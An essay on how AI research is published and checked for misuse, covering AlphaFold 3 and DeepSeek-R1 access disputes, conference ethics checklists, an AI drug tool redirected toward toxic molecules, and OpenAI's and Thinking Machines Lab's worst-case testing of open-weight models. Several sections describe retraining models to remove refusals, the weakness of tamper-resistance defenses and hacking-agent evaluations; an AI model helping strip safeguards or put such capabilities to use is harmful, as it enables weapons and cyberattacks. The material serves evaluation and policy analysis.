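A hosted model is enough for most tests of behaviour, provided the company lets testers choose their own inputs and keeps the tested version available so that later researchers can rerun the test. Gundersen and colleagues worry about the growing number of papers that report experiments on language models whose code and training data are private. Outsiders may be unable to reproduce the results independently or find out what in the training caused an effect.

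Giving a reviewer a copy of the code works well for checking claims about it. At least one person outside the company can then see whether the program matches the paper, and this adds little risk of misuse if the reviewer keeps the copy private. Readers have to trust the reviewer, as they do with most of what a journal publishes. Gated access works better for longer projects, such as studying a model's internal workings, which take more time than peer review allows.

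### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and other researchers extended it to design new proteins and to predict how proteins fit together. On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, a group that includes many drugs. This time the companies released no code. They offered a website where researchers could make ten predictions a day for non-commercial use, with small molecules chosen from a fixed list.

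Structural biologists objected within hours. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*'s editors by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, complained that nobody could use the website to test predictions about new drug-like molecules, which were among the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. He told GEN he had warned the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and that they then gave him no chance to review the revised version.

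*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, gave the journal's reasons in a statement to Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). The journal's policy favours making code available on reasonable request but allows exceptions. Skipper said that in deciding, editors consider "the potential implications for biosecurity", among other things, and look for substitutes that support reproducibility. In this case the substitute was pseudocode, a readable step-by-step description of the program that a computer cannot run. Wankowicz and colleagues replied that turning it into working code would take months, and that even then restricted access might prevent anyone from confirming that the copy matched the original.

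In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature* also argued that private companies pay for most of the world's research but publish little of it in peer-reviewed journals, so a journal that insists on code may see less of their work. The argument has some merit, because a paper with pseudocode gives other scientists much more than a trade secret does. But it is a reason for flexibility towards companies and has nothing to do with biosecurity. Critics told GEN that *Nature* was applying one standard to universities and another to industry. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, suggested that the companies could have posted the paper as a preprint until the materials were ready.

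The biosecurity argument is hard to assess from what the companies disclosed. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that they had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. His reported remark seems to support release but does not distinguish between the website and downloadable weights. The companies also had a commercial reason for caution, since Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs with pharmaceutical partners. Biosecurity would not explain why a reviewer could not see the code in confidence.

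After the protest letter had gathered more than 500 signatures, the companies announced that they would release the model, including weights, for academic use within six months. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) dates the release to 11 November. The code for running the model came under a licence that barred commercial use, and access to the weights required Google's permission.

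Google DeepMind has since moved the *AlphaFold 3* code to the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the weights are still available only on request. On the request form, the company asks applicants for an organisational email address and evidence that their organisation exists. Only non-commercial organisations qualify. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's output to train a similar system, and each copy contains an identifier that could help Google trace a leak.

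These terms seem designed mainly to protect the business. A ban on training rival systems does little for biosecurity, and a university scientist is not obviously less likely than a company chemist to misuse the model. But the identity check and the identifier could deter misuse as well as unlicensed sale. The release let approved academics test large numbers of new molecules, but they could not repeat the training because the training code was still missing a year later (Drug Discovery Online, 2025).

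AlQuraishi's group had meanwhile started to rebuild the system from the pseudocode. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of universities and companies, released OpenFold3 with its training data, training code, weights and evaluation scripts. The consortium reports that the model is competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule, although predicting how antibodies bind to their targets remains difficult. Other open models of this type were already available.

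The published description was therefore enough for others to reproduce the system independently, as *Nature* had hoped, but this group took 22 months to release a full public package. Withholding the code could also only delay anyone with the skill and money to rebuild the system. Similarly, independent copies of GPT-2 appeared while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

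DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of R1, its model for mathematics, coding and similar problems, in January 2025, before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 17 September. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Because the release came first, the reviewers could improve public knowledge of the model but could not affect the decision to release it.

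R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. The reviewers asked for more detail on its safety and the kinds of data it was trained on. DeepSeek's team added both and toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent and argued that outsiders will struggle to judge how risky a model is unless companies make much of this work public.

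The company also advised developers who use open-source models to put comparable safety measures in their own applications, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). This is sensible advice for a business building a product, but it does not stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, and neither would peer review.

Peer review made the training method much easier to repeat. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, explains the method in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model attempts a problem several times, say 15. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get nothing, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on a starting model that already gets some answers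 right, and a laboratory that tried it on a weaker model could fail to reproduce the result even though the paper was accurate.

Because DeepSeek kept the training data private, outsiders could not check some of its claims. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the starting model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Tunstall could not be completely sure that R1 hadn't copied, but pointed out that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it could work without such copying. Those attempts do not rule out that DeepSeek copied anyway.

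The missing data also makes R1's test scores harder to interpret. A model may solve a mathematics problem by working it out or because it saw the answer during training, and Kambhampati thinks nobody can generally tell which from the result. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published in Springer Nature Communities, called the R1 paper's safety evaluations limited and proposed compulsory documentation of training data and independent audits. An audit might settle the question about OpenAI's output without making the data public.

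### What conferences ask for

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, which have less time than *Nature* to negotiate over each paper. Gundersen and colleagues reviewed the reproducibility checklists of several leading conferences, including NeurIPS 2023. NeurIPS asked authors to share their data and the code for both the method and the experiments, and to describe the important details in the paper even if they shared code. None of the conferences they reviewed made sharing compulsory. Gundersen and colleagues cite one count in which only 46% of papers claimed to have open-sourced their code.

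Because sharing is voluntary under these rules, an author with dangerous code can keep it private without an exemption. Gundersen and colleagues would prefer a stricter rule that makes authors share code and data by default and justify any exception. They give patient privacy as an example of a good reason. Conferences could reject a paper outright if its reasons were poor. An author might also cite a risk of misuse, and reviewers would have to decide whether the risk was real or an excuse for commercial secrecy. The ethics statements that some conferences require might help, but authors write those themselves.

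Under responsible disclosure, which prestigious security conferences already required in 2019, researchers tell a software's maker about a flaw before publishing the attack. Once users have installed a fix, publication does much less harm, and other researchers can still check the finding. This works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

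### Whether restricted access can replace release

The scientific argument for releasing weights is weaker if outsiders can check most claims without a public download. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that developers can pursue each of the expected benefits of open release in less risky ways, though all the alternatives have shortcomings. The benefits they consider are outside evaluation, faster progress, and wider control over AI.

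As the main alternative to open-sourcing a model for evaluation, Seger and colleagues propose structured access, in which researchers and auditors use the model through a controlled connection with permissions suited to their work. Developers could also organise secure collaborations, release models in stages, and give the public more say in how they build and govern AI. Seger and colleagues think open-sourcing has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but they are concerned about future models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

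They also reject the comparison with open-source software, where publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. Finding a weakness in a large model takes a lot of time and money, and repairing it is often difficult even for the developer. An attacker who has the weights can study them for exploits and remove the safeguards. More outside testing therefore doesn't guarantee a safer model.

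The obvious objection to gated access is that the developer chooses who checks its work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page says that the company grants access to the weights "at Google DeepMind’s sole discretion". The company may well approve nearly every academic who applies, but a researcher who plans to publish an unflattering comparison cannot be certain of approval. Scientists at rival drug companies, who have the expertise and the motive to find faults, do not qualify. A company could also favour friendly testers without openly refusing a critic.

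Someone other than the developer could choose who checks the work. A journal could refuse to publish a paper unless its reviewers get the code, and a public institute could decide which researchers may study a model, under security rules agreed with the developer. Seger and colleagues want standard-setting bodies and governments involved in release decisions, which would also limit a developer's discretion. An independent gatekeeper would need money, technical staff and some power over the company, and it would have to use that power. *Nature* could have refused to publish the AlphaFold 3 paper until reviewers got the code, but it did not.

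Whoever controls access to a model, however fair, would be better at supporting checks than at supporting new work. An auditor can say in advance which claims need testing and what access the tests require. The people who extended AlphaFold 2 did not have to explain their plans to Google DeepMind, and some of them probably could not have done so before trying the code. Enabling such work is a good reason to publish the weights of a model with little potential for harm. Withholding a dangerous model's weights means losing such work, and hosted access can recover only part of it.

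## How authors and conferences try to foresee misuse

Authors can hold back dangerous work only if they notice that it is dangerous. A large laboratory may have a safety team to look for problems. Most academic authors have only their own judgement, a conference form, and perhaps a reviewer who raises a concern.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to search for new drugs. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a Swiss conference on weapons threats invited the company to explain how someone might misuse such software. Its researchers had worked on neurotoxins, but "the thought had never previously struck us," they wrote in a 2022 commentary by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical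 weapons* (2022).

To prepare the talk, Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, set the software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it rated as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Both men were uncomfortable with this and stopped without refining the list or making any of the molecules.

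The researchers published a warning but showed the details of their method only to the journal's reviewers. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the editor and reviewers then cut more. Someone trying to repeat the work would have wanted these details, but a drug company could understand the warning without them.

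*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, points out that the demonstration showed how easily people can redirect such software but did not show that the molecules were toxic, since nobody tested them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had often failed in practice. She thought regulation based on this result could be premature.

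Urbina and Ekins thought of the misuse soon after someone asked them about it. This suggests that conference forms could help authors foresee misuse, although weapons specialists had asked the company a specific question and most forms are much vaguer. The demonstration also brought the idea worldwide press coverage, which is the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. Ekins now questions whether the work should have been done at all, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting.

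### Questions to ask before a release

Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed three conditions for lasting misuse and, for each one, more detailed questions that an author can ask about any new capability.

| Stage | What an author should ask |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Are people with harmful aims likely to notice the capability? Could they convince whoever pays for their work that it is effective? |
| Deployment | What skills would they need? Could they reproduce the capability from what the author publishes? How easily could they remove its limits? Does it fit into something they already do? Do other systems, such as phone networks that let callers fake their number, make it more useful? |
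| Sustained use | Does the misuse pay, allowing for the chance of getting caught? Can the people doing it tell whether it is working? |

These questions are more useful than asking whether anyone has misused the technology yet. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of such a product made harmful use much less likely. For over a year, only people with technical skill could make good synthetic faces, but then websites began offering them to anyone. People running fake accounts could immediately use these pictures instead of stolen photographs, which investigators can trace with an image search.

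An author who works on image generation may know little about fake accounts, so Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted researchers to consult people who study the relevant kind of abuse. They also described problems that reviewing papers one at a time cannot solve. Two harmless pieces of research can become dangerous when someone combines them, and a field can reach a dangerous capability through small advances, none of which seems worth stopping.

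Partnership on AI, an organisation whose partners include companies and research groups, has published a draft list of questions. Some cover who might want to misuse the work, whether they have the resources, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. Others are hypothetical. In one, authors imagine that a year from now they regret publishing, and explain why. In another, they imagine that they regret not publishing. Including both is a good idea because considering only harm will make almost any release look unwise.

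### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

After two years of meetings with researchers and other groups, the organisation set out a fuller programme in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made two recommendations each to individual researchers, to the people who lead research, and to conferences and journals:

1. Researchers should report what their paper contributes and what it is for, its likely consequences, and how much computing power it took.
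2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review consequences early, while a team can still change its plans.
4. Research leaders should commend people who point out possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how well authors have dealt with the consequences of their work.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to judge the risks themselves.

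The computing figure matters for misuse because it indicates what someone else would have to spend to train a similar model. Partnership on AI advised authors to focus on the consequences their own paper adds and to cite earlier work for the rest. This avoids repetition, such as the same discussion of surveillance in every paper on face recognition.

The most important part of the programme is probably that a paper's discussion of risk is judged separately from the risk itself. If a conference rejects papers because of the dangers their authors admit, authors will admit fewer. Under the proposal, peer reviewers would credit a paper for a candid account of a serious risk. The expert panel would assess the risk itself and look for a way to publish the work safely, for example with some parts removed. But authors who expect the panel to read their discussion would still have a reason to play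 down the danger.

Partnership on AI acknowledged other risks in the programme. Researchers might treat it as box-ticking and come to resent it. A completed review could create a false sense of security, and a published list of possible misuses could serve as a guide for criminals. The organisation suggested that such a list could be shared with reviewers but not published. It called its recommendations a first step. They are based on consultation and experience in other fields, not on trials.

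### NeurIPS, from statements to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, experimented with requiring every submission to discuss the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked. The organisers wanted authors to consider "nefarious uses" of their work. They did not reject papers on the basis of the statement alone, but reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers.

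The advisers received only 13 papers, in a year when the conference published 1,898 impact statements. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. The advisers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted. This saved effort, but researchers whose weaker papers were flagged could take the project elsewhere without an expert looking at it.

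In 2021 NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines and a checklist, which also covers reproducibility. Authors now state whether their research follows the conference's code of ethics and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. If they answer "no" or "not applicable" to the second question, they should explain why. The guidance printed in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tells authors to consider three sources of harm: a system that works as intended, a system that gives wrong results, and misuse. It suggests remedies such as gated release and monitoring. It also acknowledges that many papers are basic research with no particular application.

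The answers depend heavily on who fills in the form. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tests how well AI can verify scientific research, and its authors answered that they "don't see negative societal impact in this work". *ARA* (2026), which describes an AI system that assesses whether research is reproducible, answers the same question by pointing to a discussion of how such tools could affect peer review, where human reviewers already increasingly use language models. The two projects differ, but anyone worried about AI taking over the checking of science would worry about both.

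Other conferences rely more on reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the review form for ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Reviewers can flag a paper, explain their concern and tick the kind of expertise an ethics reviewer would need. The choices include discrimination, privacy and security, legal compliance, and "inappropriate potential applications". The form has no separate box for deliberate misuse. Flagging is optional, so a paper gets ethics review only if a technical reviewer notices a problem and flags it.

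Security conferences have gone further, perhaps because their authors routinely build attacks. USENIX Security requires authors to identify who could gain or lose from the work, weigh the harms, explain their decision to proceed, and list their mitigations or the risks they have left unmitigated. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien compared USENIX Security's 2026 rules with those of five other security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't comply with their rules, but two give authors only a sentence or two on what to write.

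### What authors write

Two papers from 2021 analyzed the NeurIPS statements of 2020. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 and sorted them by how positive, specific and certain they were, and by subject, such as bias, jobs, privacy and the environment. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, compiled all 1,898 and examined how engagement varied with research area, country and type of employer. Misuse was only one of many subjects the conference had asked about, so an author could write a thoughtful statement about the energy used in training without mentioning misuse.

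*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises formulaic statements and ends with two versions of its own, which it labels effective and ineffective. The ineffective version states that the researchers obtained the papers they studied legally. The effective one identifies a real risk specific to the work: readers could treat the study's suggestions as another checklist, which would worsen the problem it describes. But it ends its discussion of risks by asserting, with little support, that the benefits far outweigh them.

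The most direct figures on misuse come from research on AI agents that break into computer systems. A company can use such an agent to test its own defences, and a criminal can use one to attack someone else's. In June 2026, for *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito collected 54 papers published from 2023 onwards that presented such agents. The share of papers that reported each practice was as follows.

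| Practice | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment itself, for example by isolating the agent | 91% |
| Mentioning that others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Giving a concrete example of misuse or its effects | 35% |
| Taking a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers | 15% |
| Explicitly weighing harms against benefits and stating a decision | 7% |

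The risk that an automated attacker might attack the wrong people is hard to miss, yet 43% of these authors did not mention it. Many of the others only mentioned it. Researchers publicly released the code in 39% of cases, and in 7% they said they had withheld or restricted it for security reasons. Only two papers acknowledged that better language models would make the same agent more dangerous, although a user can usually swap in a newer model with little effort.

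Happe and Cito could count only what authors reported. For some of the 43% of papers that did not mention whether the code was available, the team may have kept it private because of the danger. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules, so the figures show how authors behaved when they had more freedom over what to include. Repeating the study in two years would be a good test of the rules.

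### Why researchers do not anticipate harm

Urbina and colleagues said they had overlooked misuse because nobody had trained them to think about it and machine-learning research did not require it. They also worked mainly on computers, and associated security concerns with people who handled dangerous chemicals and germs. None of these reasons involves indifference. Do and colleagues (2023), who studied how computer scientists think about consequences, distinguish effects that researchers did not intend from effects they did not anticipate. Urbina's team neither intended nor anticipated misuse, but a team that publishes an attack tool with a sentence about possible abuse has anticipated misuse without intending it. More training would have helped Urbina's team much more than the other team.

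At the Partnership on AI's meetings, some researchers saw their job as advancing science and did not think it included considering the consequences of their work. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The organisation doubted whether researchers were the right people to judge those consequences, since few have training in risk assessment or the social sciences. It still wanted them involved because they know best what their systems can do.

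Researchers also have reasons to keep quiet about harms they do foresee. They may fear losing a grant, having a paper rejected, or getting stuck in a review while a rival publishes first. Researchers who choose an employer with no review process can publish more and advance faster. These pressures were raised in consultations that did not measure them, so it is hard to say how much of the silence comes from ignorance and how much from self-interest. This matters for conferences because a list of questions helps authors who have not thought about misuse but does little to make reluctant authors disclose it.

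### A statement from October 2026

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) includes a fuller statement than most. The researchers studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe, for instance because loading the model could run hidden code on the user's computer. More than 5,000 open-source projects referred to at least one of these models. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2027.

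The paper's ethics appendix identifies the people affected, including the developers whose code was examined, and acknowledges that attackers could use the findings to look for targets. It gives three reasons for thinking the danger is small: the flaws were already public, the paper describes patterns of code in general terms, and it contains no working attacks. Readers can check all three, and together they make a reasonable case that the paper adds little risk.

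Nguyen and colleagues write, under the heading "Decision to publish", that they went ahead "because the benefits outweighed the harms". The appendix lists who could benefit and how, but it does not estimate the benefits, the harms, or how many developers are likely to act on the findings. The study found developers using flagged models despite public warnings, which gives some reason to doubt that many will. The stronger argument for publishing is probably that the companies that run model-sharing sites and maintain the common software for loading models could do more than developers by making the safe settings automatic.

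The appendix also leaves out the most relevant release decision, which was to make the dataset and code available so that others could repeat the study. A list linking unsafe models to the projects that use them could save an attacker some searching, even though each entry was already public. The appendix does not discuss this risk, the reasons for publishing anyway, or whether anyone warned the affected projects first. Publication was probably still the right choice, because an attacker could assemble the list from public sources and defenders need to know the size of the problem.

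The conference published a summary of its reviewers' views with the paper. It lists two concerns, how well the method compares with simpler ones and the lack of evidence that attackers could exploit the uses the method found. Neither is about the ethics statement, but the second affects the balance between the danger and the benefit of publishing. If few of these uses are exploitable, both are smaller than they seem.

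### Whether ethics review changes what authors publish

Critics call such statements a formality. The best test of this charge is *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which followed papers after reviewers had objected to them. It used the records of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes all its submissions and reviews public, and found 2,498 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the 2,498 papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found 446 later public versions of these papers and compared each with the original.

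In 217 papers, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by adding safety tests, removing information that identified people, or restricting access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably expect a new set of reviewers to miss it. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews, but only three agreed. One thought peer review was "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip.

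These results support the charge, but the 83% of papers without a substantive change is not a failure rate. Some flags were presumably mistaken, and an author who disagrees with a flag has no reason to redesign a study. The flags also covered consent, bias and privacy as well as misuse. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag would not appear in the sample. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the reviewers.

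The study also left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. A conference has the most influence over these papers because it can require changes before accepting them. NeurIPS did this with seven of the 13 papers its advisers saw in 2020, and the editor and reviewers of Urbina's commentary removed details that its authors had been willing to print. In both cases, people who could refuse publication asked for something specific. There is much less evidence that a statement helps when authors write it for themselves and nobody acts on it.

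Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the issue without seeing the previous verdict. Disclosure would take little effort and would remove the advantage of trying another conference. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper is written, when authors can still alter the experiment. Early review would have suited Urbina's team, which had doubts only after running the software, but it would add work for overstretched reviewers.

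Neither reform would affect authors who publish outside conferences. Anyone can post a paper online and upload the code and weights the same day. When a model is released before peer review, as DeepSeek's R1 was, any check has to take place inside the organisation that trained it.

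## How labs test what a model would let a misuser do

The simplest safety test is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. This is a reasonable way to learn how the model will respond to most users, but a poor guide to what a determined misuser could do with downloaded weights, because that person can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

### Why refusal tests are not enough

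A model that refuses to help a misuser may still be able to. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but it scored higher than the experts after the researchers retrained it.

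Many people retrain models in this way. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who studies how to make safeguards harder to remove, counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Developers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, with little success. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only a few minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

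Refusal scores also depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine models on two standard sets of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer result. All nine scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, but their scores on the adversarial part of FORTRESS ranged from 36.0% to 96.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT and had the lowest score on FORTRESS.

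A developer planning to release weights needs to know what the model could do if a skilled person altered it. One way to find out is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer tries to make its own model as capable of harm as a skilled misuser could make it. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, imagined a misuser with technical expertise, good computing infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This misuser could collect specialist training data and retrain gpt-oss, but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match.

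OpenAI's researchers studied biology and hacking, two of the three areas of severe risk that the company tracks. They left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the level that worried OpenAI, and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests. They also trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser, and trained another version on hacking exercises. Removing the refusals only slightly reduced the model's general ability. To avoid helping real misusers, they published only an outline of the training and kept the retrained models private.

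OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of its closed models. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what a misuser might get from the public version by tricking it. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below that level too. But OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

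The four biology tests gave these results for the retrained model.

| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about practical know-how | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
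| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failed experiments | Worse | Significantly better |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. Biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in the lab and that nobody could find online. They then described what would happen if someone did a particular step wrong, and the model had to identify the mistake. The test used 52 procedures, and 12 other experts answered the same questions for comparison. The retrained model did worse than human experts, even though the researchers had given it extra practice at finding faults in procedures.

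SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. These covered dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology problems and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results are slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, in which gpt-oss was behind o3 on three of four. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the results don't show whether gpt-oss was ahead of the best open-weight models available when OpenAI released it.

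The researchers tested hacking ability with five simulated computer networks and with puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Retraining slightly raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

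The original gpt-oss had never refused these hacking tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Web browsing hardly helped either. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking itself.

A hacker can try more than once, however. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with this formula:

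1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If α were 1, the attempts would be independent. With values fitted to the test results, the model would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone with plenty of money who is privately searching open-source software for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

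Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

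Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote in the conference version of their paper that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This may well be right, but the study measured only what the model could do. Harm also depends on who downloads the model, what they want to do with it and what else they need.

### What the gpt-oss tests left uncertain

OpenAI retrained its own model, gpt-oss, but compared it with unaltered versions of rival open-weight models because it did not have the capacity to retrain them all. The rivals would probably have scored higher after the same training, so the comparison is likely to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what misusers could already do. For a release decision, overstating that risk is safer than understating it, but the study cannot show how dangerous the existing open-weight models would be if skilled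 people retrained them.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps show whether gpt-oss had reached a dangerous level of capability. But the two models could be equally capable and still pose different risks, because OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 but not people who download gpt-oss.

The retrained model may also fall short of the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, such as the lack of real, previously unknown software flaws in the hacking data. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have got better results by having several AI agents share a task. Further training on biological texts might also have added knowledge that the model lacked. These limitations will matter more over time, because the weights stay available while tools and training methods improve.

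The tests measure the risk of real harm only indirectly, because most of them consist of harmless questions about skills that a weapon-maker would also need. A model could score well and still leave a novice unable to grow a pathogen, or score badly and still help in some way that the tests did not cover. Some margins of error were several points wide, about as large as some of the gaps between models.

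Finally, OpenAI judged its own release. It chose the imagined misuser, the tests and the comparison models, and its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations to the researchers and the group. But OpenAI had limited the review to additional tests and ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. The recommendations also had to concern catastrophic risk and be achievable in 14 working days with data OpenAI could obtain. The review was a useful check on the experiment, but METR had no say in whether OpenAI released the model.

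Even so, OpenAI published the study in detail, which makes it much easier to criticise than most work of this kind. Several of the objections above come from the study's own limitations section.

### How Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model accepts text, images and audio, so the company had to test more kinds of input than OpenAI did for gpt-oss, which accepts only text. The company released a smaller version on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), and explained its assessment of both models the next day.

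Thinking Machines Lab says it assessed the model by running its own tests, giving four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuning the model to find the worst it could do.

The internal tests covered three areas:

- Weapons and hacking, including whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings.
- General misuse, including harmful tasks that the model could carry out with software tools.
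- Harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a similar but harmless request. The pairs show whether a model recognises harm or just refuses anything that looks suspicious.

Inkling and Inkling-Small performed about as well as other open-weight models in all three.

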